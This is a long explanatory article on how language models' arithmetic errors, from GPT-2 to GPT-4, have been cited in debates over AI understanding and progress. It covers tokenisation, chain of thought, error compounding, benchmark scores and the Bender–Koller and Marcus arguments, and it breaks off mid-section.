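# How arithmetic failures have been used as evidence in debates over AI progress

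## How language models handle numbers, and how a failure becomes an argument

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. These models write fluent prose and usable computer code, but for years they have also got simple sums wrong. Since 2019 critics have cited these errors as evidence that the systems do not understand what they write, or that the whole approach will stall. Defenders have blamed the test conditions, or predicted that larger models and better training would fix the problem. The debate has continued through several generations of models. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the medals that AI systems had won at international mathematics competitions with the mistakes such systems still made when adding two long numbers.

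Judging either side takes some knowledge of how a number gets into a language model and how an answer comes out.

### How a number gets in

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design that passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are often several letters or digits long, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The layers transform these lists, and the network uses the result to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes text generation as this loop. The pick is often partly random, so a model can get a sum right on one try and wrong on the next.

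A language model has no built-in calculator. If it adds, it uses a method learned during training, which may differ from the one taught in school. The interpretability company Goodfire studied one model that computes 6 + 8 through several smaller sums in parallel, each tracking only the remainder after division by a particular number. The total leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 10, 4 when divided by 5, and so on, and enough of these remainders together identify 14.

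The rule for cutting text is called tokenisation, and it can split numbers in odd ways. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, used byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most common neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary is full. The algorithm takes no account of meaning. The blogger nostalgebraist showed in *bpe blues* that "farther" is a single token in mid-sentence but is split into "F", "art" and "her" at the start of one. Numbers were also split inconsistently. Singh and Strouse (2024) point out in *Tokenization counts* that 710 might have a token of its own under this scheme while 711 did not. GPT-3's tokeniser left some four-digit numbers whole but split others into two and two digits, or one and three.

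Designers later tidied this up, in different ways. Meta's Llama and Llama 2 split every number into single digits, according to the short history in Hugging Face's *From Digits to Decisions*, and Llama 3 then went over to groups of three. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a token for every string of one, two or three digits and cut longer numbers into threes from the left. GPT-5 kept that arrangement. So a model of this type receives 8302080 as "830", "208", "0". Singh and Strouse use that number in an addition that shows what the cut does:

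| Number | Cut into threes from the left | Cut at the commas |
|---|---|---|
| 8302080 | 830 / 208 / 0 | 8 / 302 / 080 |
| + 3529456 | 352 / 945 / 6 | 3 / 529 / 456 |
| = 11831536 | 118 / 315 / 36 | 11 / 831 / 536 |

In the right-hand column the groups simply add up: 8 + 3 is 11, 302 + 529 is 831, 080 + 456 is 536. In the middle column nothing lines up, because the answer has one digit more than the numbers above it and every cut has shifted by a place. The sum is the same, and a person would hardly notice the commas. (For GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the commas raised accuracy.)

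The order of writing is also a problem. A person with a pencil starts from the right and learns about the last carry at the end, but a language model normally writes the leftmost token first. To write "118" correctly, it must account for any carry from the five digits to the right before it has written them.

### Direct answers, written-out steps and tools

A direct answer is one the model gives without any working before it. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, attribute the difficulty to the fixed number of layers, because the network cannot spend longer on a hard problem than on an easy one before it has to produce output. The limit is on how many operations can follow one another, each using the result of the last, within a single run. Total computation still grows with the length of the input, whose tokens are processed in parallel, and with the length of the answer,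 since the network runs once for each token it produces.

Models can get round that limit by writing out intermediate steps. Nye and colleagues called the space for these steps a scratchpad, and the technique is now usually called chain of thought. To add 29 and 57, the model first writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and finally 86. Each written token goes back in as input for the next run, so the network can read the carry from the text instead of holding it internally. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) state in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that, without written steps, a network's depth caps the number of operations it can perform in sequence, and that T written steps raise the cap to T. They also trained small transformers on problems such as repeated squaring, where each stage seems to need the one before.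 Models that wrote out steps succeeded with a modest number of layers, while those that did not needed many layers or failed outright.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows that the problems a transformer can solve depend on how many intermediate steps it writes. A number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length adds little power, while a number proportional to the length itself adds real power. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the length, an idealised transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time, including school multiplication. These theorems establish that suitable settings of the network's internal numbers exist, but do not guarantee that training will find them. Reasoning models, which became common from late 2024, learn to write long working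 before they reply, usually through reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for right answers.

The third route is tool use. The model writes a calculator request or a short program, other software runs it, and the result comes back as text. The arithmetic is then exact, but the model can still make mistakes before or after the calculation. Bie and colleagues saw a model with access to a tool sometimes fail to use it and sometimes miscopy the result. A score with a tool therefore measures whether the model sets up the right calculation and reports the result correctly, which is a different skill from multiplying.

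### Why small error rates look like collapse

Multiplying two d-digit numbers by the school method takes d × d products of single digits, so two four-digit numbers need 16 and two nine-digit numbers need 81. Suppose a model gets each product right with probability 0.99 and the errors are independent, and ignore the carries and the final addition. The model then gets all 16 products right 0.99<sup>16</sup> of the time, or about 85%. It gets all 81 right about 44% of the time, because there are more products to get right, even though its accuracy on each one is the same.

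In general, if a task has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, then

accuracy = p<sup>n</sup>.

| Chance that each product is right | 4 digits (16 products) | 9 digits (81 products) | 20 digits (400 products) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 44% | 2% | almost 0% |
| 0.99 | 85% | 44% | 2% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 92% | 67% |

The model in the middle row gets 99 in 100 intermediate products right by construction, but a chart of its results would show decent accuracy at four digits and very poor accuracy at twenty. Someone looking at that chart might wrongly conclude that the model had never learned to multiply.

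Most arithmetic tests use exact-match accuracy, the share of answers that are right in every digit. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that this scoring makes steady improvement look like a sudden leap. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and a model's chance of getting each token right rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The expected number of wrong tokens falls gradually from 2.5 to 0.5, while exact-match accuracy, the per-token chance raised to the fifth power, jumps from 3% to 59%. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI explained in its account of the work that exact-match scoring gives a one-digit slip the same score as a wildly wrong answer.

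The obvious remedy is partial credit, but it can give a high score to an answer that is far off. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7000. Exact match is the right measure for someone who needs the sum, but a poor one for predicting how the next model will perform, because it discards most of the evidence of improvement among weaker models.

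The formula has also been used to support opposite conclusions. People usually cite it to show that errors pile up over a long task, and one argument that language models have a built-in limit rests on this. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses it to argue that once each step is fairly reliable, a small further gain in reliability greatly lengthens the task a model can manage. When p is 0.99, a model has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps without error, enough for eight-digit multiplication. When p is 0.999, it has the same chance of finishing about 693 steps, enough for 26-digit multiplication.

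The formula p<sup>n</sup> is only an approximation. Schaeffer and colleagues say that its independence assumption is false and that they use it because the resulting curves look right. The formula also ignores that real models' accuracy varies over the steps of a long task and that they sometimes catch their own mistakes. Bie and colleagues did find that it roughly fits errors in carrying. The more serious problem is that a tester cannot use the formula to infer a model's accuracy at each step from a single score. A model that gets each intermediate product right 99% of the time and a model with no method at all both score close to zero at twenty digits. To tell them apart, a tester has to try shorter numbers or look at the wrong answers.

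### What a wrong answer can support

If a model gets most nine-digit multiplications wrong, a modest conclusion is that this model cannot do the task now. A stronger conclusion is that no system of this kind can. The strongest is that the system lacks understanding, so progress will stall. All three are based on the same wrong answers, but the stronger conclusions require more assumptions.

Even the modest conclusion holds only if the test gave the ability a fair chance to show. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, separate performance, or how well a system does on a task, from competence, or what it could compute under ideal conditions. They give the example of a student who fails a problem in mental arithmetic but solves it at once with pen and paper. A language model that must answer directly is in a similar position to the student without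 paper. The test may also demand some extra skill unrelated to the one under study. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested the same abilities, including reasoning by analogy and judging grammar, in more and less demanding ways. The more demanding tests gave lower scores, especially for small models. Other processes inside a network can also hide an ability. Some small transformers trained on a form of addition had already developed a general method while memorised answers were still spoiling their results.

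This defence is easy to abuse, because one can always say that the model had the ability and the conditions hid it. The defence is justified only when somebody changes the conditions and the model answers correctly. Until then, it is safer to report only that this model failed when asked in this way.

A critic who generalises from one model's failure to every system of its kind must also claim that the failure comes from something they all share. That can't be size, training text or the way the tokeniser splits digits, since the next model can differ in each. The best support would be a proof, and *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) comes close to providing one. It considers transformers with a fixed number of layers that write out the product with no working. If the network's internal numbers have only a small fixed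 number of bits, as in some compressed models, the network's size must grow faster than any fixed power of the number of digits being multiplied. Multiplying ever longer numbers is therefore impossible for networks of reasonable size. But if the precision grows slowly with the length of the input, which is how the paper models ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, a network with a fixed number of layers can do it, with a width that grows only as the square of the number of digits. So the general claim that no transformer can multiply directly is false, at least as a claim about what a network could in principle compute. Whether training produces such a network is an empirical question, and the impossibility proof doesn't cover systems that may write out steps or call a tool.

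The claim about understanding needs still more evidence. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) set out the reasoning behind it in *Deflating Deflationism*. If a system has some capacity, it should succeed at every task for which that capacity is enough, so a failure at one of them should make us less confident that it has the capacity. They illustrate this with a student who does well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor would rightly suspect cheating or memorised answers. The inference is reasonable, but it works only if no equally good explanation of the failure leaves the capacity intact, and a single isolated failure rarely meets that condition. People reliably misjudge certain questions about combined probabilities, but psychologists do not conclude that people cannot reason about probability at all. Failures that turn up whenever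 someone slightly rewords the question are much stronger evidence that the capacity is missing.

Correct answers don't settle whether a model is competent at addition either. Millière and Rathkopf note that a model relying on a giant table of memorised sums would not be competent, whereas one that had learned a general method would be, even if no human adds that way.

Even if a system does not understand arithmetic, it does not follow that progress will stall. That conclusion also requires that progress in other areas depends on this understanding, and that no change in scale, training or tools will supply it or make it unnecessary. The first premise seems natural because people learn arithmetic before higher mathematics, and someone who cannot add will not get far with calculus. Whether a language model's abilities build on one another in the same order is an empirical question that a failed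 sum cannot answer.

Four questions help to distinguish these conclusions in each case. What did the testers ask the model to do? What were the test conditions, including the number of digits, whether the prompt contained solved examples (a few-shot prompt), whether the model had extra training on the task (fine-tuning), whether it could write out steps or use a tool, and how its answers were scored? What did the testers, or the people who cited them, conclude from the failure? Do later models still fail in the same way, and if not, what changed?

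## GPT-2 and sums a child can do, 2019–2020

GPT-2 got even tiny sums wrong, and critics first cited its failures on problems such as three plus five, or two trophies plus one more. Carrying, accumulated errors and the uneven splitting of digits can't explain these mistakes, because each sum takes only a step or two and the testers spelled the numbers out as words. From these errors, critics argued more broadly that a system trained only on text cannot learn what words mean, and that data alone will not produce intelligence.

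### Three plus five

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) prompted GPT-2 with the words "Three plus five equals". They used a public website running a version with 774 million parameters (the numbers set during training). The largest GPT-2 had 1.5 billion. They printed five random completions in an appendix. Four gave the answers seven, six, ten and five. The other closed a quotation mark right after "equals" and continued with a story about people named Blake and Ruby.

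A model that gave the right answer a third of the time would still miss all five tries in about 13% of such tests. The appendix therefore shows that GPT-2 was unreliable on this sum, but leaves open whether it had a weak tendency to answer "eight". A tester with full access to the model could have looked up that word's probability directly.

The completions also read like scraps of fiction. The "seven" belongs to a conversation between Elsa and Olaf from *Frozen*, and the "six" is followed by a priest gurgling on the radio. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to continue web text, and people in stories sometimes get sums wrong. *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the dispute, describes this kind of test as "out-of-task". Its example is that "pigs fly" may well be a more common phrase than "pigs walk", so a good predictor of text will often prefer the false statement. A perfect copy of a human writer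 would also fail if testers marked its stories for factual accuracy.

Bender and Koller used the sum to illustrate an argument about meaning. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language, above all what the speaker is trying to get across. They write this relation as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intention it can convey, and they define understanding as getting from e to i. A language model is trained only on the expressions, so they argue that it cannot learn the relation from any amount of text.

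Bender and Koller's best-known illustration is an octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands, becomes very good at predicting one islander's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that person's place. It might manage small talk. But if the other islander is running from a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, they think the octopus would have nothing useful to send back, because it has never come across a bear or a stick.

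Bender and Koller treat arithmetic as another world outside language. A reading test named DROP asks questions that require simple calculations on the contents of a paragraph, and they tried a sum on GPT-2 to get a sense of how a language model would perform. They concluded that the task was beyond the current ability of GPT-2 and, they would argue, of "any pure LM", meaning any system trained only to predict text.

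That last phrase is a forecast that Bender and Koller's thesis doesn't require. There are only a hundred sums of two single digits, and a system could memorise them all as strings of words without connecting them to quantities. Bender and Koller allow that memorised responses might earn high scores on tests where nobody expects perfection. They could have predicted that text-only models would soon get small sums right and still held that the models did not know what the words meant.

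Bender and Koller also made a concession about computer code that seems to apply to sums. They argue that a model trained only on the text of Java programs could not learn what the programs do. Colleagues pointed out that public code includes unit tests, short checks that state the output a program should give for a certain input. Bender and Koller agreed that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from these tests, but only if a human developer first equipped it to recognise and interpret them. *To Dissect an Octopus* replies that the system may need very little equipping. When the next piece of text is the expected output of a function, predicting it well amounts to working out the function. Similarly, predicting the word after "three plus five equals" requires producing the total, from memory or by some method.

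### Trophies and cookies

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, began posting GPT-2's mistakes on Twitter in autumn 2019. In January 2020 he gathered them into an essay in The Gradient, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. When a prompt said that someone put two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. When a prompt described four plates with one cookie on each, it gave the number of cookies as "24, 5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) includes a problem in which six frogs sit on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-2 gave the total as seventeen.

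Marcus was arguing against empiricism, a tradition he traces to John Locke, which holds that a mind needs little built-in structure and learns nearly everything from experience. Nativists, including Marcus, hold that people and animals start out with some of this structure, such as ways of representing objects, space and time. GPT-2 had none of it. OpenAI had trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million websites, and Marcus considered it about as close to a blank slate as anyone could build, so it should have worked if Locke was right.

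Marcus found the errors informative because they were half right. GPT-2 did supply a number after "the total number is", so he argued that it had learned what kind of word belongs there but had not kept track of how many trophies were on the table. To do that, a system needs an internal model of the situation that it updates with each event, so that adding one trophy to two makes three. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told *The New Yorker* that predicting the next word perfectly would be equivalent to understanding. Marcus replied that prediction is only one part of comprehension. He judged that the experiment in Locke's hypothesis had so far failed and that it was time to consider investing in other approaches.

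The two number prompts are weak evidence on their own, because Marcus printed only one completion of each and himself noted that GPT-2's answers varied wildly from one trial to the next. His better evidence was a pilot benchmark from December 2019, on which GPT-2 scored about 20.6%. The blog New Savanna, in *GPT-2 sure demos impressively* (2019), passed on a warning from the linguist Mark Liberman that AI researchers had learned decades earlier not to trust "evaluation by demonstration". Liberman was talking about people dazzled by GPT-2's fluent output, but his warning also applies to judging the model by a single bad output.

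### LeCun's reply

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied to Marcus on Twitter in 2019. By Marcus's account in The Gradient, LeCun dismissed the errors as a quirk of numbers in a network that nobody had specifically trained on them. Marcus answered that GPT-2 made the same kind of error when the prompt contained no numbers. In one example, the speaker leaves some keys in a pub and goes home, and GPT-2 puts the keys "on that old genie in a little tower in England somewhere". In another, a water bottle breaks and all the water comes out, and GPT-2's continuation leaves a few drops of beer.

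This was a good answer, because the failures are more likely to have a common cause if a model also loses track of keys and water. But it also weakens any argument from arithmetic. If the sums are only one symptom of a general failure to follow events, a model that gets them right may still have the general problem. Marcus said as much more than three years after the exchange, in *Gaslighting and reality in AI*. He wrote that the trouble was language models' lack of robust models of how events unfold over time, and had never been maths as such. He stood by that "100% even today".

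LeCun moved closer to Marcus on the larger question. In *How New are Yann LeCun's "New" Ideas?*, Marcus points to an essay that LeCun later wrote with Jacob Browning, which argues that language input alone is not enough. But in November 2025, in *The false glorification of Yann LeCun*, Marcus was still complaining that LeCun had been hostile to these points in 2019 and had since presented them as his own.

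### The same prompts on GPT-3

OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. It had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, and OpenAI again trained it only to predict text. The blogger Gwern Branwen tried several of Bender and Koller's prompts on it and, according to *To Dissect an Octopus*, it got the arithmetic right. With some coaxing, it also produced passable advice about the bear.

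Marcus's own tests also showed the change. Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, published 157 trials from August 2020 in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020). A colleague with access to the model ran the prompts. GPT-3 correctly answered seven to the frog problem. But when someone with 15 trophies on a shelf sold five and added a new one, it gave the new total as 15 instead of 11. Marcus and Davis commented that this made the successes less impressive.

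A typing slip changed GPT-3's answer to one of Marcus and Davis's arithmetic items. Sixty potential jurors arrive, 38 go home, and the prompt ends at "a jury of". The first version had an accidental space at the end, and GPT-3 continued with "twelve", the usual size of a jury. Without the space it gave the right answer, 22. Marcus and Davis blamed the tokeniser. To a tester who saw only the first version, GPT-3 would have seemed to know the phrase "a jury of twelve" but be unable to subtract.

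In another item, three sisters get two dolls each and then pass some on. GPT-3 got every sister's total wrong in both runs. Both times, its totals added up to six, the number of dolls, but with only two runs that may be luck.

These trials cannot be used to estimate GPT-3's success rate, because Marcus and Davis designed the prompts to be hard and threw out those that a game built on GPT-3 answered sensibly. They called their own totals "essentially meaningless". The trials do show that GPT-3 could do some sums of this kind and not others.

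For *My Bet*, a June 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander took nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed in the 2020 essay and gave them, word for word, to the latest version of GPT-3.

| Prompt, shortened | GPT-2 | GPT-3, 2022 version | Alexander's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies, then another | five | three | right |
| Four plates, one cookie on each | 24 | 4 | right |
| Keys left in a pub, speaker goes home | on an "old genie" in England | in my purse | wrong |
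| Bottle breaks, all the water comes out | drops of beer remain | a third of a litre remains | wrong |
| Drinking bottles of hydrochloric acid | you get sick of it | you probably die | right |
| Anvil dropped on a foot | the foot cramps up | the foot bleeds | unsure |
| Grew up in Mykonos, speaks fluent … | Creole | Greek | right |
| Grew up in Trenton, speaks fluent … | Spanish | Spanish | unsure |
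| Grew up in Hamburg, speaks fluent … | English | German | right |

The model answered both number prompts correctly but failed the ones about the keys and the water. Alexander wanted to know whether OpenAI had patched in answers to Marcus's published examples, so he also tried a similar new example for each and concluded that it had not. His check addresses patched-in answers, but it can't show whether the training text had come to include many more puzzles of the same type, and OpenAI kept that text secret.

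Some of the remaining failures came from the wording. When asked directly where the keys are if someone leaves them on a table in a bar and goes home, the same model answered that they were on the table in the bar. Alexander thought "My keys are now" sounds like the start of a sentence about keys that have moved, so "in my purse" is a fair continuation. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, an earlier rerun of Marcus's examples, used a prompt that introduced the physicist Stephen Hawking as a man who answers even silly questions clearly and correctly. GPT-3 then handled all the examples well. These results support the complaint that the original prompts had never properly asked for a right answer. But GPT-3 gave the right totals for the trophies and cookies on Marcus's original wording, so wording can't fully explain GPT-2's failures.

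Davis noticed a weakness in Alexander's method, which retested only prompts that the older model had failed. If a model answers each prompt in a set correctly half the time, at random, then about half of its failures will come out right when rerun on the same model, even though it hasn't improved. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, responded to a companion test in the same post, where Alexander had rerun six of their GPT-3 prompts. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus reported that Davis had worked through the full set and found a more modest change. Some answers that had been wrong were now correct, but others had gotten worse.

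This matters less for the sums than for the keys, because OpenAI had by then tested GPT-3 on thousands of additions, and it scored high on two-digit numbers. The evidence of improvement in arithmetic therefore does not depend on the examples about trophies and cookies. Language models no longer have trouble with sums this small.

### The forecast and the thesis

The forecast that no pure language model could add three and five had failed by August 2020, a month after Bender and Koller presented their paper. The 2020 results are better evidence against it than Alexander's, because the model Alexander used had been further trained with human feedback, and Bender and Koller could fairly say that such a system has learned from more than form.

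Their thesis about meaning is harder to refute. They say that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test", but they don't say which test. As *To Dissect an Octopus* points out, this claims only that some such test exists, so passing any particular test cannot refute it. Getting sums right rules out one of an open-ended set of candidates, though it might make a reader somewhat less confident that the set includes a test no text-only model will ever pass.

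Bender and Koller had considered a similar case. Some translation programs learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no matched translations. If these ever became as accurate as programs trained on matched pairs, Bender and Koller wrote, that would seem to contradict their conclusion, though they suggested that accurate translation may not require understanding. One can reasonably say the same of addition, since a pocket calculator adds perfectly and understands nothing. But then GPT-2's wrong answers were not evidence that it failed to grasp meaning, because right answers would not have shown that it did. *To Dissect an Octopus* makes this point to readers who dismiss GPT-3's successes, and argues that they should be as sceptical of the appendix.

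Bender's later comments suggest that she would readily give up the arithmetic example. In the online chat at the 2020 conference, she said that the octopus was there to show "what is missing in O's (and thus modern LM's) input", and that whether it could fool anyone was beside the point. She repeated the argument in a Weights & Biases interview, *Emily M. Bender — Language Models and Linguistics*, and in University of Washington course slides written after ChatGPT's release. Read this way, the thesis is about what the training data contain, and removing the appendix on arithmetic would not weaken it.

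Marcus's case against Locke was easier to challenge because he had presented GPT-2 as an experiment, and a larger model could produce a different result. GPT-3 had no more built-in knowledge of number than GPT-2 did, and it counted the frogs correctly. So a lack of innate structure cannot explain why GPT-2 answered seventeen. Marcus could still cite the 15 trophies as evidence that the larger model was unreliable, which it was in 2020, but that is a weaker criticism than saying that learning from data had failed. GPT-3 did not prove Locke right about people either, because it learned small sums from far more text than any child will ever read, and children may well learn them in another way.

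## GPT-3's addition and multiplication scores, 2020–2022

Hand-written prompts about frogs and trophies could show only that GPT-3 got some small sums right and others wrong. OpenAI published the first large set of scores in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3. It tested GPT-3 and seven smaller models of the same design on ten kinds of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 problems of each kind. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right but about three-quarters of the four-digit additions wrong, so people who disagreed about its prospects could cite the same table.

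### Scores by number of digits

A typical question was "What is 48 plus 76?" GPT-3 had to answer directly, and Brown and colleagues counted an answer as right only if it matched the correct one exactly. The prompt contained zero, one, or fifty solved examples. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Task | No examples | One example | Fifty examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-digit addition | 76.9 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
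| 2-digit subtraction | 58.0 | 86.4 | 98.9 |
| 3-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 48.3 | 78.7 | 94.2 |
| 4-digit addition | 4.0 | 14.0 | 25.5 |
| 4-digit subtraction | 7.5 | 14.0 | 26.8 |
| 5-digit addition | 0.7 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| 5-digit subtraction | 0.8 | 3.8 | 9.9 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 19.8 | 27.4 | 29.2 |
| Three single digits, such as 6 + (4 × 8) | 9.8 | 14.3 | 21.3 |

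Including one solved example in the prompt raised GPT-3's score on two-digit addition from 76.9% to 99.6%. One sum is not enough to teach addition, so GPT-3 must already have been able to add, and the example mostly clarified what kind of answer the question called for. Testing without the example therefore understated GPT-3's ability.

The low score in the last row is surprising because the problems use only one-digit numbers. GPT-3 had to combine operations, such as multiplying and then adding, before it produced any output, and it answered only 21.3% of the problems correctly. Brown and colleagues took this score as a sign of some robustness beyond single operations. The score is also what one would expect if direct answers leave too little room for operations that depend on one another.

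The "two-digit multiplication" test included some easier problems. Brown and colleagues drew both numbers at random from 0 to 99, so in 19% of the problems at least one number had a single digit. If GPT-3 got all of those right, it got only about 13% of the others right.

Smaller models did far worse. These are the scores with fifty examples for the four largest:

| Parameters | 2-digit addition | 3-digit addition | 2-digit multiplication |
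|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| 175 billion | 100.0 | 80.4 | 29.2 |

The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 got most three-digit addition problems wrong, but the 175-billion-parameter version got most of them right. OpenAI had not trained either model specifically to add. This suggested to optimists that a still larger model would handle longer numbers, and several later disputes are about whether that inference was justified.

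### Did GPT-3 memorise the answers?

Two-digit addition has only 10,000 possible questions, and a model trained on much of the web may have seen most of them with their answers. Three-digit addition has a million. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training text for the three-digit problems in their test, written either with a plus sign and an equals sign or with the word "plus". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 had answered about 1,600 of the additions correctly, so it could have copied only a small fraction of those answers from text in those two forms.

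The search would have missed sums written in any other form, such as the additions without plus signs that fill shop receipts, account books and football tables. Such text would have to cover most of a million pairs to explain the score, which seems unlikely, but the search doesn't rule it out. It also provides no evidence about the perfect score on two-digit numbers, where memorisation is much more plausible. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) raised the same worry about GPT-3 in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, and thought that testers should rule out the influence of overlaps with the training text before crediting a model with reasoning.

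Brown and colleagues also looked at GPT-3's wrong answers and found that it often failed to carry a one. A model that looked up whole sums in a memorised table would be no more likely to make that mistake than any other, so they concluded that GPT-3 was attempting the calculation.

But a model that had memorised only the hundred sums of two single digits, and applied them column by column, would also miss carries, answering 75 to 47 + 38. Missed carries are therefore evidence against memorisation of whole problems, but are consistent with memorisation of single-digit sums without carrying. The perfect score on two-digit addition is evidence against the latter, since 45% of those problems need a carry from the units. A model that looks up single-digit sums and also carries correctly is using the method children learn at school, so calling it "memorisation" is not much of a criticism.

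Razeghi and colleagues ran a test that comes closer to distinguishing knowing how to add from recognizing a familiar phrase. They replaced the word "plus" with the symbol "#", so that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, had to infer the operation from solved examples. With sixteen examples, it answered 89% of the ordinary addition problems correctly but only 26% of the altered ones. This is evidence that GPT-J depended on the usual wording. However, the change also required the model to identify the operation before using it, and the score doesn't show which step went wrong.

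### How the tokeniser cut long numbers

GPT-3's addition scores fell much faster after three digits than a steady error rate per digit would predict. Its score of about 80% on three-digit addition is what it would get if it had an independent 93% chance of getting each digit of the answer right. At that rate, it would have scored 75% on four digits and 70% on five, but it scored 25.5% and 9.3%. Something else seems to have gone wrong at four digits.

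One possible cause of GPT-3's arithmetic failures is the tokeniser, which Gwern Branwen and nostalgebraist both blamed at the time. A participant in a LessWrong thread, *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?*, counted the number tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, which GPT-3 reused. It had single tokens for 819 of the numbers up to 1,000, but for only 88 more up to 10,000. Numbers in a sentence normally follow a space, and 505 of the numbers up to 1,000 had a token that included the space. So GPT-3 often received a three-digit number as one token, but nearly always received a four-digit number as several. The participant suggested that a model might need to have just ten number tokens, one per digit, to learn operations such as carrying.

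This might also explain why GPT-3 was better at subtracting three-digit numbers than at adding them, which would be odd in a child. About half of the three-digit additions have a four-digit answer, and none of the subtractions do.

Outsiders could not retrain GPT-3 with another tokeniser to check whether tokenisation affected its arithmetic. Singh and Strouse instead tested its successors, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, by adding commas to numbers, which changes where the tokeniser splits them. On ninety additions of seven- to nine-digit numbers, with eight solved examples in the prompt, adding commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

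Singh and Strouse ran several checks on GPT-3.5 that counted against two other explanations for why commas helped. One was that the model had seen more sums with commas. A dollar sign, a hash or a space in the same positions worked about as well, although hardly anyone writes 8#302#080. The other was that the additional tokens gave the network more computation. Singh and Strouse also put separators where the tokeniser would have cut anyway, and added spaces around the plus and equals signs, but neither change raised accuracy to the level reached with commas.

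When the answer had more digits than either number being added, so that the token boundaries no longer lined up, GPT-3.5 got only about 8% of sums written without commas right. Its first three digits were always correct, and whenever it gave a wrong answer of the right length, the fourth digit was wrong. When the answer had the same number of digits as one of the numbers, commas made little difference. Accuracy did not depend on how many carries a problem needed. Singh and Strouse argue that the errors of a model loosely matching each sum to similar ones in its training text would not follow such a regular pattern, and that GPT-3.5 was probably using a systematic but flawed method.

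GPT-3.5 could also work around the flaw when the examples in the prompt showed it how to repeat the problem with commas before answering. It then did nearly as well as when the original problem had commas. Using commas only in the answer helped less.

The effect was weaker in GPT-4, especially in the June 2023 version, and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which Singh and Strouse presume was a smaller model. Larger scale seems to have partly offset the effect.

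None of this proves that the tokeniser caused GPT-3's drop at four digits. Singh and Strouse say the best experiment would train the same model on the same data with different ways of splitting numbers into tokens, which a university can't afford at GPT-3's size. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin ran a similar, smaller experiment in *Investigating the Limitations of the Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks* (2021). They fine-tuned a 220-million-parameter version of T5, a Google language model, on 1,000 additions and changed only how they wrote the numbers.

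| How they wrote 832 | What the model learned from 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| 832 | hardly any two-digit addition, and nothing from five digits up |
| 8 3 2 | much more, falling to zero at fifteen digits |
| 8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0 | nearly perfect addition up to fifteen digits |

In the last format, a marker after each digit gives its place value. Results differed greatly between formats, even though the sums were the same. With far more training examples, every format reached at least 97% accuracy on numbers of up to thirty digits, so awkward tokens made addition much harder to learn but did not prevent it.

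### Common numbers and rare ones

Razeghi and colleagues suspected that a model's accuracy depended on how often it had met the numbers in a problem. OpenAI kept GPT-3's training text private, so they used GPT-J and two smaller models from the research group EleutherAI, whose training text is public. They counted how often each number occurs in it. Then they had the models multiply numbers below 100 by numbers from 1 to 50, and calculated what they call the performance gap:

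gap = accuracy on the most common tenth of numbers − accuracy on the rarest tenth.

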